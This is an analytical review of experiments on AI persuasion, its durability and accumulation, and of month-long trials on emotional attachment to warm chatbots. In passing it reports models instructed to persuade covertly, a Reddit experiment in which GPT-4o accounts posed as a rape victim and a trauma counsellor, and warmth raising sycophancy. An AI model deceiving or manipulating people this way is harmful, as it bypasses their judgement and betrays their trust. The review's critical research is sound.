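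Hackenburg and colleagues leave open how AI would compare with people by voice, on video or face to face, but they caution against expecting too much from human warmth. In earlier studies, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and adding good listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Those studies tested what a person gains from being seen or from listening well, not whether an AI would remain more persuasive if it and a person had to speak at the same pace.

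In text, AI's lead over skilled people matters in practice, because a campaign that uses a chatbot has no reason to slow it down and can hold thousands of conversations at once. This is one reason for the paper's concern that influence could pass to whoever controls the best systems.

### Donations to Save the Children

Participants can move a slider on a screen without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations of real money. AppcoUK supplied a team of canvassers that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. After about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

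Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21p per person), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (about 7p). In the June version of the paper, the increases were 17.2 and 6.4 points, so the AI's advantage over the canvassers grew from about 11p to 15p in the revision.

The June abstract called the AI "nearly 3x more effective", and the newer figures put the ratio above three. This ratio is quite uncertain because the June interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8. Their true effect could have been almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate, and either would change the ratio greatly. The difference in pence is more reliable, with a June interval of 6p to 15p. In the June version, the AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

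Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including six it had not been instructed to use. For instance, they felt that it did more to help them plan how to act. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is better across a broad range of techniques. But people who like a conversation may rate it highly on everything, in which case the seven ratings would mostly measure that overall impression.

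Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. Donors the AppcoUK team had recruited in earlier years gave about £36 on average. Participants in the experiment were giving away part of a small bonus from the study, and someone could well be generous with that bonus and still refuse a monthly direct debit.

### Signing real petitions

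Several of the same researchers had already tested whether AI can get people to take political action. They ran two experiments in the UK, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Participants were asked about a real petition, such as one by Liberty against facial recognition or one by Compassion in World Farming to end the suffering of mother pigs. They then talked with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. Afterwards, they could enter their name and email address in a pop-up window, which sent them straight to the petition's website.

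The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points, meaning that about 20 more people in every 100 signed. A shift on the agreement scale can't be read as a number of people in this way.

The comparison group talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as recycling or antibiotics, so nobody made the case for the petition to them. The 19.7-point difference therefore includes any effect a leaflet or a canvasser would also have had. The study can't show how large that effect is because no group heard the case from a person.

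The researchers also measured how much each kind of conversation changed people's opinions of the petition and the organisation behind it. They found no evidence that the conversations with larger effects on opinions also had larger effects on actions. Providing information again helped to change attitudes, but they found no evidence that it helped to change behaviour.

The second experiment compared eight strategies for prompting action. Some were emotional, such as evoking outrage or getting people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing. Others led people through a series of small commitments, helped them make a concrete plan, or explained what a signature would achieve. All eight prompted more action than the strategy that had worked best on attitudes, and the differences among them were small.

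### Why opinion change is a poor stand-in for action

Most studies of AI persuasion measure opinions because doing so is cheap and quick. Anyone who uses the results as a guide to behaviour has to assume that whatever changes opinions most will also change behaviour most.

An opinion test and a count of signatures can rank two chatbots in opposite orders. Suppose one chatbot talks to people who oppose a petition and moves them from 20 to 40 on an agreement scale. That is a huge effect, but they still disagree, so hardly any of them sign. Another chatbot talks to people who already support the petition at 80. It barely changes their view, but it reminds them that signing takes thirty seconds, and half of them sign.

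The same problem could affect advice based on opinion studies. A company that wanted to limit its model's influence might look for conversations full of facts, since those moved opinions most in 2025. It could then miss a chatbot that uses few facts but is very good at getting people to commit themselves.

A correlation may still exist even though the experiments found no evidence of one. The eight strategies were about equally good at prompting action, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Comparing conversations that differ greatly in how much action they produce would be more informative. The experiments undermine the use of opinion scores to predict which model or strategy will be best at getting people to act, but they don't suggest that attitudes are irrelevant to behaviour.

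For the same reason, the AI's lead over debaters on policy questions did not guarantee that it would beat fundraisers at raising money. Hackenburg and colleagues had to test that separately, using different instructions for the AI. We can't infer much about voting from a signature or a donation of a few pence, because people vote in private and usually days or weeks after any conversation about it.

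### What a human opponent adds, and what is missing

Comparing models can show that one chatbot is 3 points more persuasive than another, but both might be poor persuaders. Including skilled people gives a familiar standard of comparison. The debaters' 8.3 pp is roughly what several hours of research and years of practice can achieve under these conditions, and the AI achieved about 12.9 pp.

Comparing AI with skilled people also cancels out some of the artificiality of an experiment. Unusually patient participants probably inflate both sides' effects similarly, as they do in a comparison of models, so the AI's lead is more trustworthy than either effect alone. The result also bears directly on whether a campaign that already employs people to type messages to strangers would persuade more strangers by using an AI instead.

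The debaters and canvassers were anonymous strangers, unlike most human persuaders. People often take political advice from friends, relatives or colleagues whose judgement they know. Participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a human, so the human persuaders couldn't benefit from being human, and the AI avoided any distrust of machines. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, which suggests that this distrust may not matter much.

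The participants had also agreed in advance to pay attention. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and contrasts it with the American midterm elections of 2026, when a few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand people contacted. A test in which everyone listens therefore leaves out a large part of a canvasser's job, which is getting people to listen. The figures don't show that AI is worse at this than human canvassers, since many people ignore them too.

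Linch counts many of these missing skills as persuasion, including building relationships and holding the attention of a mass audience. Using this broader definition, and giving more weight to what AI seems to achieve outside experiments, Linch places current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. This is compatible with the experimental results, because a system could beat world champions at typed arguments with strangers and still be mediocre at persuasion in general.

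The experiments may also understate what AI can do, because an ethics committee won't approve a chatbot that lies freely about who it is. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement through deception. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich let GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Some of its accounts claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. In an OpenAI test, paid raters placed the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured success differently, so deception may explain only part of the gap.

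## Whether the effects last and add up

The persuasive effects described so far were measured minutes after a conversation. Conversations in January do little for a campaign that needs votes in May if their effect is gone by February. But even small effects could matter if they last and people keep returning to the same chatbot.

To find out, researchers go back to the same people and ask the same questions again. *Retention* is the share of the immediate effect that they can still measure:

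retention = persuasive effect at the follow-up / persuasive effect straight after the conversation

The control group also has to take the second survey, because events between the two surveys can change everyone's opinion. In the railway example, the government might reopen a popular line.

### One month later

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again a month after the first of the 2025 experiments. Their analysis covers people who answered both times and had either talked with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o or read a message from it. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

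| | Straight after (pp) | One month later (pp) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten YouGov issues | 8.8 (8.0 to 9.6) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
| Conversation, wider set of issues | 9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| 200-word message, ten YouGov issues | 6.1 (5.0 to 7.2) | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that a conversation with AI can change opinions durably, and the intervals support this. But the last row weakens their finding that a conversation persuades more than a message. The conversation's lead was 2.9 pp immediately afterwards and about 0.1 pp a month later, a drop too large to attribute to chance alone. The true lead after a month could still be a point or two, because the estimate for the message is imprecise. Still, most of the extra effect of the back-and-forth seems to have faded.

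Other follow-ups also found lasting effects, but the amount that remained varied. In the American election experiments of Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that talking with an AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in one experiment, and that the effect persisted for a month. An earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), found that the reduction in belief persisted at a two-month follow-up.

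The subject of the conversation may explain some of the disagreement. Friends, newspapers and party loyalty push a person's view on immigration back to where it was, whereas someone who has given up a conspiracy theory may rarely hear anyone defend it. This is only a guess, because nobody has compared the two kinds of belief in one experiment with the same model and follow-up date.

Small studies can't settle whether the effects last and add up. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) re-tested 47 of its 53 participants, most of them in their twenties, after about two weeks. Its authors chose the sample size assuming a large effect, and they call for follow-ups over months or years.

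### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues sent a new survey invitation to everyone the AI models, debaters, canvassers and laypeople had tried to persuade. The median gap between the persuasion attempt and the new survey was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the third, longer than in any earlier follow-up of AI conversations that they cite.

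| | Straight after (pp) | Five to ten months later (pp) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Immediately after the conversations with AI, 48% of those who had opposed a statement supported it. At follow-up, the AI's average effect was only 1.9 percentage points, so most of those who had switched had probably gone back to their old view. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the human persuaders (interval 0.5 to 2.4), whose own effect was no longer detectable.

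The 14% is a rough figure. Dividing the ends of the AI's interval by 12.9 gives a retention of 3% to 26%, before allowing for error in the 12.9 itself. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not preregister the follow-up, meaning they did not publish their plan for it before collecting the data. Preregistration stops researchers from trying several analyses and keeping the most striking one, which matters here because the interval only just excludes zero. The team limited this risk by reusing its preregistered statistical models and changing only the ratings.

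Of the 4,055 people in the three opinion experiments, 2,782 (about 69%) answered again. They returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a person, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers corrected for who was missing, so the comparison between AI and people is fairly reliable. The 1.9 pp figure is less reliable as an average for everyone who took part. If the missing 31% had kept none of the effect, the average would be about 1.3 pp.

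An old objection to these experiments is that participants just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Even a small remaining effect helps to answer this, because few people would still do that ten months later about an issue they had discussed only once, with a stranger on a website.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effects faded faster than those of the human persuaders. They had considered this possible because the AI's long, instant replies leave people little time to think of objections, and earlier psychological research found that opinions adopted without much scrutiny tend not to last. The result doesn't show that AI persuasion lasts longer, because the estimate for the human persuaders is so imprecise that as much as 26% of their effect could also have lasted.

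### Actions do not need to last

Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 points of the bonus (interval −2.2 to 5.0), down from 14.7 in the first decision.

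When the goal is to get someone to act, the effect only has to last until they do. A fundraiser may not mind if the effect fades after that, because the charity keeps the first donation. A petition also keeps a signature after the signer loses interest. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations in the last days before a vote, when even an effect that is mostly gone in a month could decide a close election.

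Some evidence suggests that choices can shift for longer. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), an experiment with 576 people in the United States, found that talking with an animated character led people to pick more sustainable products immediately afterwards than a text chat or no intervention did. At the later measurement, people assigned to a beluga whale differed most clearly from the control group. But the study compared several conditions, and the clearest of several differences is more likely than the others to be partly due to chance.

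### No single rate of decay

No constant rate of decay fits both the one-month and ten-month figures. If 40% of an effect survived each month, 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, would be left after ten months. The later study found about 14%. A monthly survival rate of 82% would match that figure, but it would leave 82% of the effect after the first month instead of about 40%.

The results would be consistent with an effect that fades quickly at first and then more slowly. People might soon forget most of what they heard but remember the one or two arguments that convinced them. The averages would be the same if a minority changed their minds for good while everyone else gradually returned to their earlier views.

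The two figures also come from different studies, with different models, instructions, issues and control groups. The later figure combines people surveyed after five months with people surveyed after ten. Differences between the experiments may explain some of the apparent curve.

Until someone surveys the same people at several dates, it's unclear whether the effect levels off at 14% of its original size or keeps fading. If 40% of an effect remains after one month and 14% after ten, and it fades at a steady rate after the first month, it loses about 11% a month. At that rate, less than 1% would be left after three years.

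### Adding up repeated conversations

Whether the last percentage point or two fades slowly or never hardly matters after one conversation, but it matters a great deal if the conversations continue. In this hypothetical example, a person has one conversation a month on the same issue, the chatbot always argues the same side, and each conversation adds 10 percentage points. The table below gives the total effect in percentage points a month after the latest conversation, just before the next one.

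| Assumption | After 1 | After 3 | After 12 | After 24 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of what remains survives each month | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Settles at 6.7 |
| 14% of each effect never fades (counting only that part) | 1.4 | 4.2 | 16.8 | 33.6 | Rises towards the end of the scale |
| 40% survives the first month, then 89% each month | 4.0 | 10.7 | 27.4 | 34.1 | Settles at about 36 |

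Under the first assumption, the first conversation leaves 4 points after a month. The second raises the total to 14, of which 5.6 survive, and the third raises it to 15.6, of which 6.2 survive. The total stops growing once each month's loss is as large as the 10 points each conversation adds. If *E* is the effect of one conversation and *r* is the share that survives each month, the total just before a new conversation approaches

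*E* × *r* / (1 − *r*) = 10 × 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 6.7

Under the second assumption, each conversation leaves a permanent change of 1.4 points. The total is smaller at first than under the other assumption, but it becomes larger after the fifth conversation and keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scale. The total also varies across the interval around the 14%. Twelve conversations would leave about 4 points at 3% and about 31 at 26%.

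The third assumption is that the effect fades along the slope that passes through both measured figures. It gives the largest total of the three after a year, because much of the effect that remains a month after each conversation is still there during the next few. A year of monthly conversations could therefore leave this person 7 or 27 points from where they started, and we can't tell from the existing follow-ups which figure is closer.

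### Would the twelfth conversation work like the first?

All three rows assume that every conversation adds 10 points. Returns must diminish at some stage, if only because the scale ends at 100, but this lowers the total only a little in the first year. Suppose the person starts at 50 and each conversation covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 100, with 14% of that movement permanent. After twelve conversations, the permanent part is about 14 points, compared with 16.8 in the table.

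A stronger brake would be that the chatbot runs out of new things to say. How strong depends on why conversations with many claims persuade people, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possibilities that their data can't separate. Each has a different implication for repetition:

- *Every claim adds a little.* Later conversations keep working for as long as the chatbot has fresh material.
- *More claims make it likelier that the person hears the one argument that appeals to them.* Once they have heard it, later conversations can do little except remind them of it.
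- *People take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.* A second long list might then work about as well as the first, or people might get used to long lists and stop being impressed.

Repetition could also slow the fading. People usually remember things longer when they have encountered them several times, so more of the second conversation's effect might last than of the first's. In that case the table would understate the total.

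Opposing messages would limit any accumulation. If the same person also had a monthly conversation with an equally persuasive chatbot on the other side, the two effects would roughly cancel, however long each lasted. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most capable systems could tilt public contests by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for. Each small effect would then push in the same direction, even if everybody had equal access to the models. The total effect on a country would also depend on how many people have such conversations.

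### Experiments that repeat the conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Their participants held about four conversations each on average, but each was on a different issue within any one study. Some people may have met the same issue again in a later study because of how participants were recruited, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to hear the same case twice.

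Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, come closer. They had 770 Italian adults talk with an AI model once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each participant kept the same model and topic throughout: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each ten-exchange session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how far the conversation had changed their opinion, and said how they would split a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity.

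The result is a public dataset for other researchers to analyse, and it can show whether people report less change in the fourth week than in the first. It is much less suited to measuring accumulation:

- The models had no position to argue for. Hidden instructions told them to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and never to let the person change the subject, so two people on the same topic could have moved in opposite directions.
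- Participants judged for themselves how much they had changed. Four such judgements don't add up to a distance from the starting point, since someone may change their mind in one week and change it back in the next.
- Everyone talked with one of the four models, so there was no control group to compare them with.

Carrillo and colleagues also lost most of their participants. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 passed the quality checks. People who finish a month of assigned debates with a chatbot probably enjoy them more than most people would, and they may be easier or harder to persuade.

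An experiment could decide between the rows of the table by randomly assigning people to one, four or twelve conversations on the same issue, with the model arguing the same side each time. It would then survey everyone, including dropouts, several months after the last conversation. Another group could talk to a chatbot arguing the other side in alternate months. This would be expensive, but AISI has already run month-long trials with thousands of people to study companionship with chatbots.

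## Month-long trials of emotional reliance

In AISI's companionship trials, people talked with a chatbot up to twenty times and reported how they had come to feel about it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials, both run between April and June 2025. In one, 2,028 adults in the UK talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session with the same model and answered a further survey about a month later. Most of the researchers work at AISI or the University of Oxford.

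Their subject was *relationship-seeking AI*, a system that behaves as if it wanted a personal bond. It jokes, claims to have feelings, talks about itself and shows an interest in users' lives. A third of the participants had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The worry is that people could become attached to such a system without benefiting from it.

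*Attachment* means an emotional tie to an AI system, which researchers measure by signs such as sadness when conversations end. *Reliance* means turning to the system for information, advice or emotional support and acting on what it says. People can have one without the other. Drivers rely on a satnav, for example, but few feel attached to it.

### A dial for warmth

Users can undo the obvious method of making a chatbot warmer, which is to tell it to be warm. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to "act more like a tool". Models with written instructions to be warm then lost about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, which erased the difference the instructions were meant to create. In a real trial, the people who disliked a warm chatbot would probably have been the first to make this request.

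The researchers therefore changed the model's internal activity. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. A *steering vector* is one more list of the same length. The software adds it to the activations at one layer, and the layers above carry on from the altered numbers:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

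λ is the setting of the dial. At 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1, it is at its warmest and most personal. At −1, the software subtracts the vector, and the model is cold and formal.

To find a suitable vector, the researchers went through these steps:

1. Three language models wrote about 5,500 test cases, such as a user asking for facts or for comfort, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply. Another model weeded out the poor ones.
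2. A training program adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and the cold ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse.
3. The researchers repeated this at several layers of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They kept the vector that changed the model's warmth a lot while doing little damage to its coherence.

In a separate check with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model seemed rose steadily with the setting, while ratings of its coherence hardly changed. At strong settings, users who asked for a different style moved the model by less than a quarter of a point. At a setting of 0, though, users could still change its style by asking, so the main results compare everyone on the two warm settings (0.5 and 1) with everyone on the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

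The dial also changes how much the model tells people what they want to hear. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, settings slightly beyond those used in the trials. People with a warm model probably also had a more agreeable one, so we can't tell from the trials whether the warmth or the agreeableness made them attached.

Besides the warmth setting, the study randomized whether participants talked about personal and emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants rated the model after each conversation, and on Fridays they answered questions about attachment. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 stayed to the end, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between conditions.

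The month also included attempts at persuasion. In the policy conversations, the model argued for the proposal under discussion. Each week, participants also talked with it about a moral dilemma, about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and about whether to stay in the study. Kirk and colleagues are keeping the results on influence for a separate paper. Those results may help show whether persuasion accumulates over time, although participants chose their own topics from a list of 25 and may seldom have returned to the same issue.

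### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but in a gambling addiction they can separate, so that someone keeps playing long after the game has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this separation in ordinary people using a chatbot.

They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was. Their main measure of wanting was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which they call *separation distress*. The table gives the average difference between warm and cold AI. Both groups talked with an AI about their assigned subject, so these differences, unlike the persuasive effects in the political experiments, are not relative to a neutral control group.

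| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Warm AI minus cold AI (pp) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (could easily be chance) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal things | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |

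The largest effects were on how people saw the AI. The effect on reliance, the outcome closest to changed behaviour, was much smaller and only just distinguishable from chance.

Over the month, the warm AI's lead over the cold one in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. About half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the warm AI, whose rating fell by 0.17 points per session, or only a little over 3 points in total. The other half came from people coming to like the cold AI more, which raised its rating by 0.19 points per session. Companies often train chatbots on people's preferences in single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues point out that such tests will overestimate how much users value warmth in the long run.

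Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.9 points a week whichever AI people had, and somewhat faster the warmer the AI was. People felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and this decline was steeper with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships, where the first excitement also fades but a sense of mutual understanding tends to grow.

Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, so it is weaker evidence of a growing desire to use the AI than it appears. Participants who had "finished this week" were stopping only until Monday in the first three weeks, but for good in the fourth. They may have been sad that it was ending without having wanted it more each week, as many people are on the last day of an evening class.

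### How warm is too warm

Most of these effects peaked at a setting of 0.5. At full strength, the model was less appealing and people became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues think people may be put off by a machine that claims to live too much like a human, much as they are by robots that look almost human.

The peak matters because commercial chatbots may be near it. The researchers collected one reply to each of 100 prompts from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The average rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28 on the Llama dial (interval 0.22 to 0.39). The paper describes this as closest to the setting with the greatest effect, 0.5, but it is only slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0. The prompts also came from test cases the team had made for its steering vector,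 and a single reply in a test may differ from how a finished product behaves after weeks of conversation. The evidence for the upward trend is more convincing than the estimate of where the 2025 models fall on the dial.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7 to 10 points over the month. But part of the reliance score is whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. People can try a suggestion for insomnia the same night but can't do much with a discussion of NHS reform, so a gap of this kind was likely from the start.

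Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed when the model had it. Personal information about participants also made little difference in the political experiments. Participants found warm models more personalised than cold ones, even when the warm models had no memory.

A month with a warm AI also changed people's beliefs about AI in general. They rated AI systems 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on actually being conscious, although most still doubted that AI systems are conscious.

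### Saying goodbye

Nearly all these outcomes are self-reported, and people can misjudge their feelings or guess what the researchers hope to find. At the end of the trial, the researchers therefore told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing at once. Pay for the session was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent a little of their own time doing it.

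In the month-long trial, 44% of participants said goodbye rather than leaving immediately. They had reported average separation distress of 66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who left immediately, so the choice seems to partly reflect attachment. Politeness is probably also a reason, since 28% said goodbye after a single session, when there was hardly time to become attached.

Overall, people with warm AI were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold AI (p = 0.389). The rate was highest for moderately warm models but was also fairly high for the coldest one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious how such a formal system would respond to a farewell. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. The curiosity explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after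 seeing the result. The goodbye rate, the only measure that required participants to give something up, therefore supports the idea that warmth creates attachment less strongly than the questionnaires do.

The difference between 44% and 28% may also reflect who was in each sample. The researchers recruited both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. People willing to talk with a chatbot every weekday may be more inclined to say goodbye to it from the start.

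Comparing warm and cold AI within each trial avoids some of this. After a month of conversations, people's intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points higher with warm AI than with cold AI. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance. Recruitment could explain this contrast only if the two samples also reacted differently to warmth. But the first group answered at the end of its last session, while the second answered a month after its only one, so any change in the second group's intentions may have faded, as changes in political opinions do.

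### No visible benefit, compared with what?

Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, general wellbeing and social contact before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Compared with cold AI, warm AI changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small effects of warmth, good or bad, on the average person over four weeks. People felt slightly better straight after talking with a warm AI, but this effect also shrank over the month.

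The paper's abstract also reports that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit. The randomised comparison can't establish this, because everyone in it used AI. If ten minutes with any chatbot had cheered everyone up equally, users of warm and cold chatbots would still have shown no difference.

The study had no randomly assigned group that used very little AI within the study, so the researchers used participants who had only one session as the baseline. Compared with them, participants who discussed policy for a month ended up with better emotional health, by 0.16 standard deviations, while those who discussed their personal lives showed no difference. The conversation topics were randomly assigned, and participants who discussed their personal lives ended up with worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.09 standard deviations.

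Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed opportunity for those who talked about their feelings. But it would be surprising if debating the NHS with a language model improved people's mental health. People who have spent a month discussing their worries may be more aware of them when they answer a questionnaire about anxiety. The baseline comparison may also reflect differences between the two samples.

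### One extra case in 23 people?

The most quotable numbers in the paper concern individuals. Kirk and colleagues estimated for each participant whether liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month, and sorted people into four profiles. They take falling liking with rising wanting as a sign of dependency. About 23% of participants had this profile, and the researchers calculate that one additional person develops it for every 23 who get warm instead of cold AI. Another version of the paper gives one in 20, along with this breakdown:

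| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% (the "dependency" profile) | 19.1% |

Even if nobody's feelings had changed, people's ratings would vary from one occasion to the next, so every measured trend would still point slightly up or down. With enough random variation, about a quarter of participants would land in each of the four boxes, and a quarter would seem to be developing a dependency.

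The other boxes are too far from 25% for the whole table to be noise. A fairer baseline than 25% accounts for the overall trends. Liking fell for 42.5% of people and wanting rose for 68.2%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 29% of people (0.425 × 0.682) would have had the dependency profile, in which liking falls and wanting rises. The observed share was lower, at 23%, because people who came to like the AI less were more likely than others to want it less too. The 23% is therefore no evidence that the dependency profile was unusually common.

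The researchers partly accounted for noise by using a statistical model that pulls each person's trend towards the average, like the one used for individual debaters. But this doesn't fix the problem with classifying people only by the direction of their trends. Someone whose Friday answers hardly changed can be assigned the average rise in distress and counted as wanting the AI more. The main text sets no minimum size for a trend, so a person whose liking fell by one point counts the same as one whose liking fell by forty.

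The gap between each person's two trends was larger in the conditions most like companionship, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations. This supports a difference between kinds of AI, but it doesn't show how many people were dependent. Trends estimated by a model also vary less from person to person than the real trends do, which can make a difference in standard deviations look bigger.

The comparison between warm and cold AI is sounder than the 23%, since noise should affect both groups equally. The one in 23 is a *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology:

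number needed to harm = 1 / (share of cases with warm AI − share of cases with cold AI)

One in 23 is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. With an overall rate of 23%, that implies rates of about 25% with warm AI and 21% with cold AI. Roughly one person in five showed "signs of dependency" on a model built to be formal and distant, which suggests that the profile reflects much besides dependency.

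The difference is also imprecise. Each side had about 800 people, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 4 points either way. The number needed to harm could plausibly be 12 or several hundred.

Kirk and colleagues tested the difference with one-sided tests, which check only whether warm AI produces more cases, not fewer. This halves the p-value when the result goes in the expected direction, and it is defensible if researchers commit to that direction beforehand. In the version with one in 20, the p-value for warmth was 0.012, so a two-sided test would give about 0.024, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for emotional compared with political topics was 0.037, which would double to about 0.074 and no longer pass.

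A government could not use even a precise figure to work out how many citizens are becoming dependent on AI. Dividing 100 million chatbot users by 23 to get more than four million extra cases would assume that all of them talk with a warm model every weekday and would otherwise have talked with a cold one just as often. Everyone in the trial used AI, and nobody chose how much to use it. The trial is an unusually clean model test, because the researchers changed one setting and recorded how people responded, but it is not a population measurement.

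### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

A slightly earlier trial had a less alarming result. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. The participants exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on the outcomes measured, which were loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of AI.

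The trials largely agree on wellbeing, since the British trial also found no effect of warmth on loneliness or social health. They seem to conflict only on emotional ties to the AI, but there they varied different things. An engaging voice is very different from a model that claims to have feelings and asks about the user's family.

Fang and colleagues also had fewer participants than the British trial. They divided them among three kinds of voice or text, with about 330 people in each group, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 0.15 standard deviations. In the British trial it was closer to 0.1. The smaller study could easily have missed an effect of 0.1, which might matter across a large population.

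*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, summarises what is apparently the same trial. According to the review, heavy or emotionally expressive use went with greater emotional reliance and loneliness in some cases, and with short-term relief or companionship in others. But the researchers assigned the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so the trial doesn't establish whether heavy use caused these outcomes. Loneliness may lead people to talk more with a chatbot, in which case limiting their use would not help them.

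Kirk and colleagues also found that heavy AI users in the British trial reported 11 points more separation distress than people who rarely or never used AI, and were 20 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Lonelier people found the AI less engaging but wanted more of it afterwards. The researchers ran 104 tests for groups that responded especially strongly to the combination of warm AI and personal conversations. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so heavy users seem to get attached to cold models too.

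Everyone in the British trial had the same short daily session, so the trial can't show whether heavy use causes any of this. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning different daily limits, say ten minutes, an hour or no limit. The higher-use groups would raise an ethical problem if participants came to harm, though many people already use chatbots that much by choice.

### Attachment or addiction

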